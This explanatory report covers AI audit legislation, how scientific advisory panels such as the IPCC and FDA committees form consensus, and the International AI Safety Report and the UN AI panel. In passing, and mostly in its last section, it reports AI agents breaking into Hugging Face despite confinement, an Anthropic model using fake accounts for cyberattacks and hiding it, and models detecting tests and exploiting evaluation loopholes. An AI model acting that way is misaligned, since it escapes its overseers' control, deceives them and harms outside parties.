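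AB 1405 bars registered auditors from auditing their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must wait 12 months before assigning a former employee of the company to audit something for which that person had material responsibility. Their reports must describe any serious gaps in their access or evidence. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating as soon as their part in the audit ends.

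The registration duty covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. It may therefore not cover a study of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, or a test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties, and far less for the leading developers. If a developer would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to finish a test that its framework requires, skipping the test would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out and impose the maximum fine. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might deter a company that can easily afford the fine.

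New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a launch.

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. Under the Code of Practice, developers promise to use independent evaluators in addition to their own staff. They may skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. While qualified evaluators remain scarce, the second exception could excuse many developers from outside evaluation.

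An auditor that breaks AB 1405 can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct. But unlike the PCAOB, which routinely inspects auditors' files, the agency investigates when it receives a report and has no explicit duty to make routine inspections. It might never learn of an auditor that did too little work, because the client may be content with an easy audit and not report it.

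### California's recommendations of November 2026

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside companies, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that his September order moved up the deadline for the SB 813 criteria and required the agency to complete the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. The order also requested advice on whether to station independent auditors inside the leading developers.

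Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most outside testing now happens shortly before release, when a developer has already spent most of the money and may be using the model internally.

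The state would also license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that these organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Access to these findings would let officials judge the auditor's work as well as the developer's. No California regulator currently has a right to read what Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

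According to CalMatters, one of the recommendations is that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no fees from developers, so auditors that take them could face greater pressure.

One funding proposal in the recommendations could work against the others by making audits more expensive. It would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If the state required audits, developers would have to pay the surcharge, but where audits are voluntary, some might buy a cheaper audit or none.

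Other recommendations would give auditors and officials more information to check. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. If the state had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, it could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

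None of this is binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he did not mention audits in his published pledge. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse the particular proposals.

### Federal proposals and other governments

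The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar model nationally. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the attacks by AI agents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic found its own incidents months after they occurred, when it searched its records following OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield also expect licensed verifiers to help insurers, who now have no trusted outside assessment for pricing catastrophic risk.

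The federal and Californian proposals resemble each other partly because some of the same people helped to shape or promote them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and has spent two years developing the idea of independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield was later one of the four experts who advised on California's recommendations.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license verifiers. A verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states. Depending on the violation, the attorneys general could ask a court to impose a penalty or stop the conduct.

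Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power to give the government. Anthropic's proposal would let it block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give it only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic would also have CAISI decide what level of safety developers must reach. OpenAI would have CAISI decide only how auditors should work, so even an auditor with an excellent method would have no official definition of "safe enough" to apply.

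Some states have made smaller commitments. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of independent verification, and in May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which companies that pass can advertise that they did.

According to the Finnish foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that a coalition of mid-sized countries could work with California to press the largest companies to follow its guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international system will be very hard to build before the United States has a national one.

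### Whether legal duties lead to minimal compliance

O'Shaughnessy also warns that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. This makes it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. A developer's staff can answer every question in a compulsory audit without mentioning an experiment that worried them, whereas a company that chooses to admit evaluators may want to hear about its mistakes.

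A developer that now gives METR employee-level access could cut back to whatever Illinois requires and still tell customers that it had passed an independent audit. Precedents give this worry some support. TÜV Rheinland made no surprise visits to PIP, and the directive did not generally require any. Polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire auditors, and many bought cheap audits that reported false readings.

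Voluntary audits depend on the company's continued consent. METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI's pilot allows, and OpenAI could decline to extend the pilot. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to an audit. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that voluntary testing can be a performance meant to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

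In the Gujarat experiment, audits were compulsory under both the old and the new rules, yet auditors were far more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that compulsion was not the main cause of the bad audits. A law on AI audits would therefore do better to regulate how auditors are chosen, paid and supervised, and to let them follow unexpected evidence, than to prescribe a long list of tests. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

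A company can offer more than the legal minimum, but outsiders have to be able to tell a thorough audit from a cursory one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its report to the company it audited but does not require either to publish it.

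## How scientific panels reach agreed findings

An audit of one company cannot settle broader scientific questions, such as how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. To answer such questions, governments often ask a panel of scientists to review the research and agree on a joint statement.

The best-known of these panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are 195 governments. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), hundreds of unpaid experts assess other scientists' findings for the IPCC, which does no original research. They publish a new assessment every five to seven years, in three volumes covering the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it.

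### From outline to approved summary

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to proceed with the report, and they agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Some governments have used this stage to influence what the report will cover. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on their role, describes objections to terms such as "fossil fuel", partly from oil producers that wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

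Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each volume choose from the nominees. These scientists must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a mix of newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports.

IPCC authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. The authors then revise the draft and send it to both governments and experts. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who do not write any of it. The IPCC (2024) requires them to make sure that the authors consider the comments properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check how an objection was handled.

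Governments have the most influence over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Their delegates go through it line by line until they all agree on the wording. The scientists who drafted the report take part, and the IPCC (2024) relies on them to keep every change consistent with the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating the wording, and the cover has to state that governments have not approved the contents in detail.

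Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, since its delegates agreed to every sentence. But it also lets governments remove accurate material they find inconvenient. In 2014, delegates approving the summary on limiting climate change cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the underlying report, where far fewer people would see them.

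### Words with fixed meanings

The IPCC uses *calibrated language*, in which each expression of certainty has a set meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. The first is *confidence*, which runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors assign it by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is high when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way, and lower when there are only a few studies and they conflict.

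The second scale is *likelihood*, which gives the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and very low confidence in a 50% estimate for an event nobody has studied. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. Authors must also give a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the rating.

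Fixed terms let readers follow how a finding changes over time. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely", an additional term for a probability of 95–100%, that human influence was the main cause. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal" and gave no probability, which the guidance allows when the evidence is overwhelming.

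The system works less well than the table suggests. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC has not updated the framework since 2010, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. In experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

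### The Himalayan glacier error

The second volume of the IPCC's 2007 assessment put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010), a letter to *Science* by four glacier specialists, showed that this would require the glaciers to melt 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999.

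The passage also contradicted itself, stating that the glaciers would probably disappear by 2035 but would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year, down from 500,000. The Himalayan glaciers covered only about 33,000 square kilometres. Cogley and his co-authors traced part of the passage to a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine story about an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The area figures seemed to come from a 1996 paper about glaciers worldwide, which gave the year as 2350. According to Yale Climate Connections (2010), the IPCC's authors had probably copied the text from an Indian environmental magazine.

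The error stayed in print for more than two years. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that Cogley looked up the sources after scientists discussed a new study of the glaciers. The Independent adds that senior people at the IPCC at first rejected doubts about the claim.

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 experts wrote the council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), and another 12 reviewed the draft. The committee was not financially independent of the system it examined, because the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, provided most of the early money through a $950,000 contract. It still criticised how the IPCC's authors had handled review comments and evidence.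 It found that IPCC reviewers had commented on the glacier claim, contrary to an MIT Technology Review report that the claim went unchallenged in review, and that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

The IPCC therefore already had a procedure that could have caught the error, but people did not follow it. The 2007 assessment drew some 90,000 comments, so a serious objection was easy to overlook. The InterAcademy Council recommended that the panel set up an executive committee to act on its behalf, and that review editors enforce the existing rules more firmly. Governments revised the procedures in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). The rules now generally exclude newspapers and magazines as sources for scientific claims, and set out how to investigate a suspected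 error.

PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) pointed out that the review did not test the IPCC's scientific conclusions. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency did check the volume for errors, and concluded that those it found did not affect the main findings. The 2035 claim had never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers. So the procedure protected the main findings better than the details of a regional chapter. The procedure also needs regular review, which should happen every five years, but governments postponed a review in March 2026, according to the IPCC (2026).

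### Panels whose advice leads straight to a decision

The IPCC's reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has three panels that are more directly involved in decisions. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the environmental effects of its loss, and the third technology and economics. Each produces a general assessment at least every four years, and the technology panel also answers specific questions from governments every year.

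Many of these questions concern exemptions. Developed countries agreed that by 2005 they would stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored crops, except where farmers had no workable alternative. A government that wants an exemption must name the crop, the amount and the reason. A committee of the technology panel assesses whether a substitute would work at a reasonable cost in those conditions and recommends an amount, which may be smaller than the request or zero. The treaty's members then decide at their annual meeting. They approved about 16,000 tonnes for developed countries in 2005, but a few dozen tonnes by 2020.

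The panel can give usable advice because the questions are narrow and governments have already agreed what would justify an exemption. Some of its members come from companies that make or use the chemicals. They know whether a substitute works in practice, but they may also have an interest in the answer, which they have to disclose.

Official declarations can miss violations of the Montreal Protocol, just as they missed Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Governments asked the panels for more information, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

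### A field or a single case

The IPCC assesses what a whole field of research has established, mostly from published studies. Other panels assess whether the evidence supports a decision about one product, and usually need the company's unpublished data to do so. The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses advisory committees for these product assessments. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel does both kinds of work.

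When the FDA is unsure about a new drug, it can put the application before a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists, usually with a patient or consumer representative. The members receive the company's analysis and the FDA's. They question both sides at a public meeting, hear from the public, and vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Then each member explains their vote. The meeting usually takes a day or two.

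The FDA does not have to follow the vote. A 2023 study of its drug committees by Daval and colleagues found that its actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021. The agency approved new products after 97% of favourable votes and about a third of unfavourable ones. An earlier study covering 2008 to 2015 found an overall disagreement rate of 22%, so the figure depends partly on which meetings and actions the researchers count. Neither rate applies to drugs in general, because the FDA tends to send committees the hard cases.

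In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of the drug's two large trials had succeeded and the other had failed. Ten members voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, none voted in favour and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced deposits in the brain that might be linked to the disease. Three committee members resigned in protest. The committee's vote made clear that the FDA was departing from its experts' advice, and on what point, although it did not stop the approval.

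A panel reviewing a single case can also see unpublished results, such as the failed antidepressant trials in the FDA's files. A panel reviewing the whole field that relied on journals would have overstated those drugs' effect, no matter how many experts it had or how closely they agreed.

### When agreement counts as evidence

FDA committee members once voted in turn, so later voters knew how their colleagues had voted. In 2008 the agency recommended simultaneous votes to stop members from influencing one another. The Marquis de Condorcet had published a mathematical basis for why such influence matters in 1785.

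Suppose nine judges have to answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes no other judge's mistake more likely. The majority is right when at least five of them are. Adding up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right gives

0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

So the majority is right about 90% of the time, far more often than any single judge.

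Now suppose all nine rely on the same source, which is right 70% of the time. They will all be right or all be wrong, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. If three of the nine share a source and the other six judge independently, the majority is right about 82% of the time.

Agreement among judges adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. A reader starts out thinking that yes and no are equally probable, and all nine judges on a panel, each right 70% of the time, answer yes. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.7/0.3, and all nine bring the odds to about 2,050 to 1. If their errors share one source, the same nine votes bring the odds to only 7 to 3.

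The claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 appeared in a magazine, a conservation group's report and an IPCC assessment, but these were closer to one source than three. Adding judges also makes a majority less reliable if each judge is more often wrong than right. If nine judges are each right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 27% of the time. Judges can be this unreliable when their field shares a mistaken assumption, although their errors would then probably not be independent.

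Scientists on a panel can never be fully independent of one another, because they read the same journals and often trained in the same places. A panel can reduce this dependence by choosing members from different disciplines and by looking for lines of evidence that would not fail for the same reason. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them.

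### Structured expert elicitation

*Structured expert elicitation* turns that suggestion into a full procedure. In a common version, each expert first gives a private estimate with a range and the reasons for it. An organiser shows everyone the estimates without names. The experts discuss why they differ, then revise their estimates privately, and the organiser combines the results. The experts don't have to agree, and a junior member can disagree with a senior one without embarrassment.

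Some organisers give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about nine of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert with only four that do is overconfident and gets less weight, as does one whose ranges are too wide to be informative.

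For example, three experts put the chance of an accident at 10%, 20% and 60%. A plain average is 30%. If their answers to the test questions earn them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the combined estimate is

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.4 × 20%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 19%

The evidence that elicitation improves judgement is fairly good. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method, a form of elicitation with anonymous rounds of feedback. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, so the benefit may come from having any sensible structure.

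Evidence also supports weighting experts by their accuracy. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 elicitations with 320 experts. About 70% of the experts did so badly on the test questions that their stated ranges were not statistically credible. Combining answers with accuracy weights usually worked better than weighting all experts equally, even on test questions that the researchers had held back when they set the weights. Other statisticians have found the advantage smaller or less certain, and Cooke has an interest in his own method.

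Elicitation cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. The test questions must have known answers, and an expert who answers them accurately may be no better than the others at judging an unprecedented event. If all the experts have learned from the same faulty study, collecting their estimates privately and weighting them carefully will not remove the error.

### Whether consensus understates extreme risks

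In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for agreement had led it to neglect unlikely but very damaging outcomes. Their main example was the IPCC's recent projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would begin to flow into the sea much faster, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. The Summary for Policymakers disclosed the omission and warned that larger rises were possible. But the range was easy to quote without the warning, and its top was lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, so a hurried reader could have thought the danger had shrunk.

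Leaving a process out of a projection has the same effect on the number as assuming it contributes nothing. Few of the scientists would have defended an estimate of zero, but the panel could agree to leave the process out more easily than it could agree on an estimate for it.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later observations and found that climate scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms of restraint. Scientists may lose more respect for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does.

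Their evidence shows that caution can bias a panel, but not that it always does. They examined a limited number of projections, and others erred toward overstatement. The glacier claim greatly exaggerated the danger. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. Warming over the next two decades was slower, partly because greenhouse gases had less effect on the climate than the scenario assumed. The evidence for understatement is strongest where scientists know that a dangerous process exists but cannot yet model it.

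A panel can report extreme outcomes without giving up on consensus, because its members can agree that an outcome is possible while disagreeing about how probable it is. Under the 2010 guidance, authors should describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end, because those can matter most for a decision. This is especially important for a "likely" range, since the true value may fall outside it up to a third of the time. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to question 22 ice-sheet specialists. Their combined judgement gave more than a 5% chance that seas would rise over 2 metres by 2100 if warming was severe. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the likely rise under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but the panel added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

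### Whether it hides dissent

An agreed figure may hide very different opinions. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. Their average is 3.9%, the same as if all ten had said 3.9%. A government would want to know which had happened, because the tenth expert may have noticed something the others missed, or may be wrong.

The IPCC's rules require authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, together with the arguments for them, and governments can have substantial disagreements recorded. These differences are easier to find in a long chapter than in a summary of a few dozen pages that every delegation has approved. FDA committees make dissent more visible by publishing each member's vote and the transcript. Elicitation studies can publish every expert's estimate without naming the experts.

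However, showing more disagreement can make a report less accurate. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting a small number of doubters to make the link between smoking and cancer seem unsettled. A panel that gave every dissenter equal space would let anyone with money create an apparent controversy. The IPCC's condition that a view have significant support helps prevent this, but the report's authors must judge what counts as significant, and they may be the people the dissenter is criticising.

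### Whether it is too slow

By October 2026, governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the IPCC's next three volumes. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that one group of countries wanted all three published in time for a formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that wanted at least some of the volumes published later.

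Supporters of the earlier date suspect oil producers of stalling. The other side argues that scientists in poorer countries need time to publish their research and take part in the reviews. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. The proposed schedules would publish the last volume between September 2028 and July 2029. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that on December 4 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable to their next in-person meeting, due in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair had told Carbon Brief in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

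This delay arose because governments have to agree on a schedule, and drafting has continued in the meantime. Even without such disputes, the IPCC's method takes years, because hundreds of authors have to read thousands of studies and answer tens of thousands of comments. The IPCC also has to stop admitting new evidence before it publishes. Its physical science volume, published in August 2021, considered only studies that journals had accepted by the end of January.

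Panels with narrower tasks are much faster. For example, the Montreal technology panel gives advice every year, and the FDA's meetings last one day. A slow panel can also produce updates between its main reports. Since 2023, a group that includes many IPCC authors has published yearly figures for emissions, temperature and other main indicators, using the methods of the last full assessment. Governments do not approve these updates line by line, so readers get them sooner, but no government is committed to accepting them.

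## Scientific panels on AI and what they can check

Two international groups of experts assess the science of AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the IPCC, both mainly review evidence that others have produced, and neither can make a company hand over its records.

### The International AI Safety Report

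The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It also issued a short update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards that November, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

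More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN commented on the draft. The countries include China but not the United States.

The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the chair and writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Governments therefore could not remove an inconvenient figure, as delegates did from the IPCC's 2014 summary. But they also have not agreed to the findings, so they can ignore the report without contradicting themselves.

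Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. Companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they can also press for gentler wording. If the companies' comments were published with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, readers could see whether the companies had corrected mistakes or pressed for gentler wording. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests the same companies' models, supplies part of the secretariat.

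The 2026 edition covers less than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left subjects such as copyright and privacy to others, including the UN panel.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and that they serve until February 2029. Two are American, two are Chinese, and the group includes 37 nationalities in all. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

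The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. The report covers subjects from economics to child safety. The panel calls the report a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and therefore some of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The panel says its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

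On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
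| Who appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; elected scientists choose among them | Britain chose the chair; countries and international organisations nominated the advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary and as a whole for the chapters | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
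| Evidence | Mostly published research | Published research and company documents; the 2026 edition stopped at December 2025 | Published research, company disclosures and outside investigations |
| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with occasional updates | Once a year, with briefs as issues arise |
| Access to companies | None beyond what companies publish or their experts contribute | Companies comment on drafts; no right to see records | No right to see records |

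### What the two groups conclude about developers' tests

Both groups doubt the tests that developers rely on. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They find that safeguards have become harder to attack, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

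The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It adds that developers set their own capability thresholds, which no outsider verifies. The panel also thinks evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including the model's tools and users, rather than the model alone.

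A panel that relies on published scores also repeats any errors in them. In its July report, the UN panel states that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Its chart ends in the spring. In June, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The rise was certainly large, but the panel's scores came from the uncorrected test.

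Neither group uses anything like the IPCC's calibrated language in its main findings. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" but give no probability for "likely", which in an IPCC report would mean at least 66%. On biological weapons, they say it "remains difficult to assess" how far practical obstacles still stop people. The UN panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the extent of the biological risk and whether existing rules for AI work.

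Such a list is useful, but it does not show how sure the panel is of everything else. The IPCC's confidence scale would help. A panel might have high confidence that models often recognise tests, because several studies agree, but low confidence in any estimate of how much this changes their scores. A developer's safety case depends mainly on the size of that change, so failing to separate the two claims would mislead readers.

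### How two findings from February stood by the autumn

The February report found that AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The evidence stopped at December 2025. In July the UN panel cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At those rates, half an hour in December would have grown by the end of September, ten months later, to between

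30 × 2^(10/7) ≈ 81 minutes and 30 × 2^(10/4) ≈ 170 minutes.

A direct measurement is harder to find. METR's June estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust, and it refers to tasks the model completes half the time, a much easier standard than reliable completion. The half-hour figure was therefore almost certainly out of date by autumn, though nobody can say by how much. The trend Bengio and colleagues described held up better than the half-hour figure, which suggests that a panel should publish the rate of change beside any such figure and say when readers should stop relying on the figure.

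The other finding concerned loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they were improving in relevant areas. In September, Bengio said on behalf of the UN panel that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". An AI system meets them when its goal conflicts with what people intended, it is skilled enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it room to do so.

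The apparent reversal within seven months reflects the two groups' different definitions of loss of control. The February report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI stopped its agents, so the July break-in does not meet that definition. The September brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The break-in comes much closer to that, because OpenAI had tried to confine the agents and failed.

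The evidence had changed too. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which said in August that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In the most serious case, an Anthropic model used fake accounts to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks and then tried to hide what it had done. The February report's warning about models that exploit loopholes in evaluations now looks well founded. But a reader who compared only the two statements on loss of control could not tell how much of the difference came from new evidence and how much from a new definition. A panel can reduce this confusion by stating where its definition differs from one that readers may already know.

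The September brief also shows how quickly a panel can work on a narrow subject. The panel released it 26 days after METR published its investigation of the break-in. The brief was labeled an "advance unedited version", and the panel promised to post updates, so readers got it before the panel had finished checking it.

### What a panel can do with each kind of claim

A panel cannot confirm a company's test result without the company's logs, but it can judge whether the test was a good one and combine the result with others. For example, a panel might want to know whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could not rule out that the models made no difference. In a hypothetical similar trial that a developer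 ran but did not publish, the estimate might be 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4.0.

A standard way to combine trials is to average the logarithms of their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise trial. Here the weights are nearly equal, and the combined estimate is about 1.8, with a range of 1.1 to 2.7. A panel with both trials would conclude that the models probably help novices, while a panel with only the published one would have to leave the question open, however carefully it worked. Combining the trials assumes that they measured the same thing, which is doubtful if the developer tested a newer model.

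A panel can do little directly to check whether a safety report is complete, because tests that a developer leaves out will not appear in the research the panel reads. The panel can say what a complete report would contain, such as a list of every evaluation the developer planned. It might also notice that one company has stopped publishing a test that all its competitors still report, and ask why.

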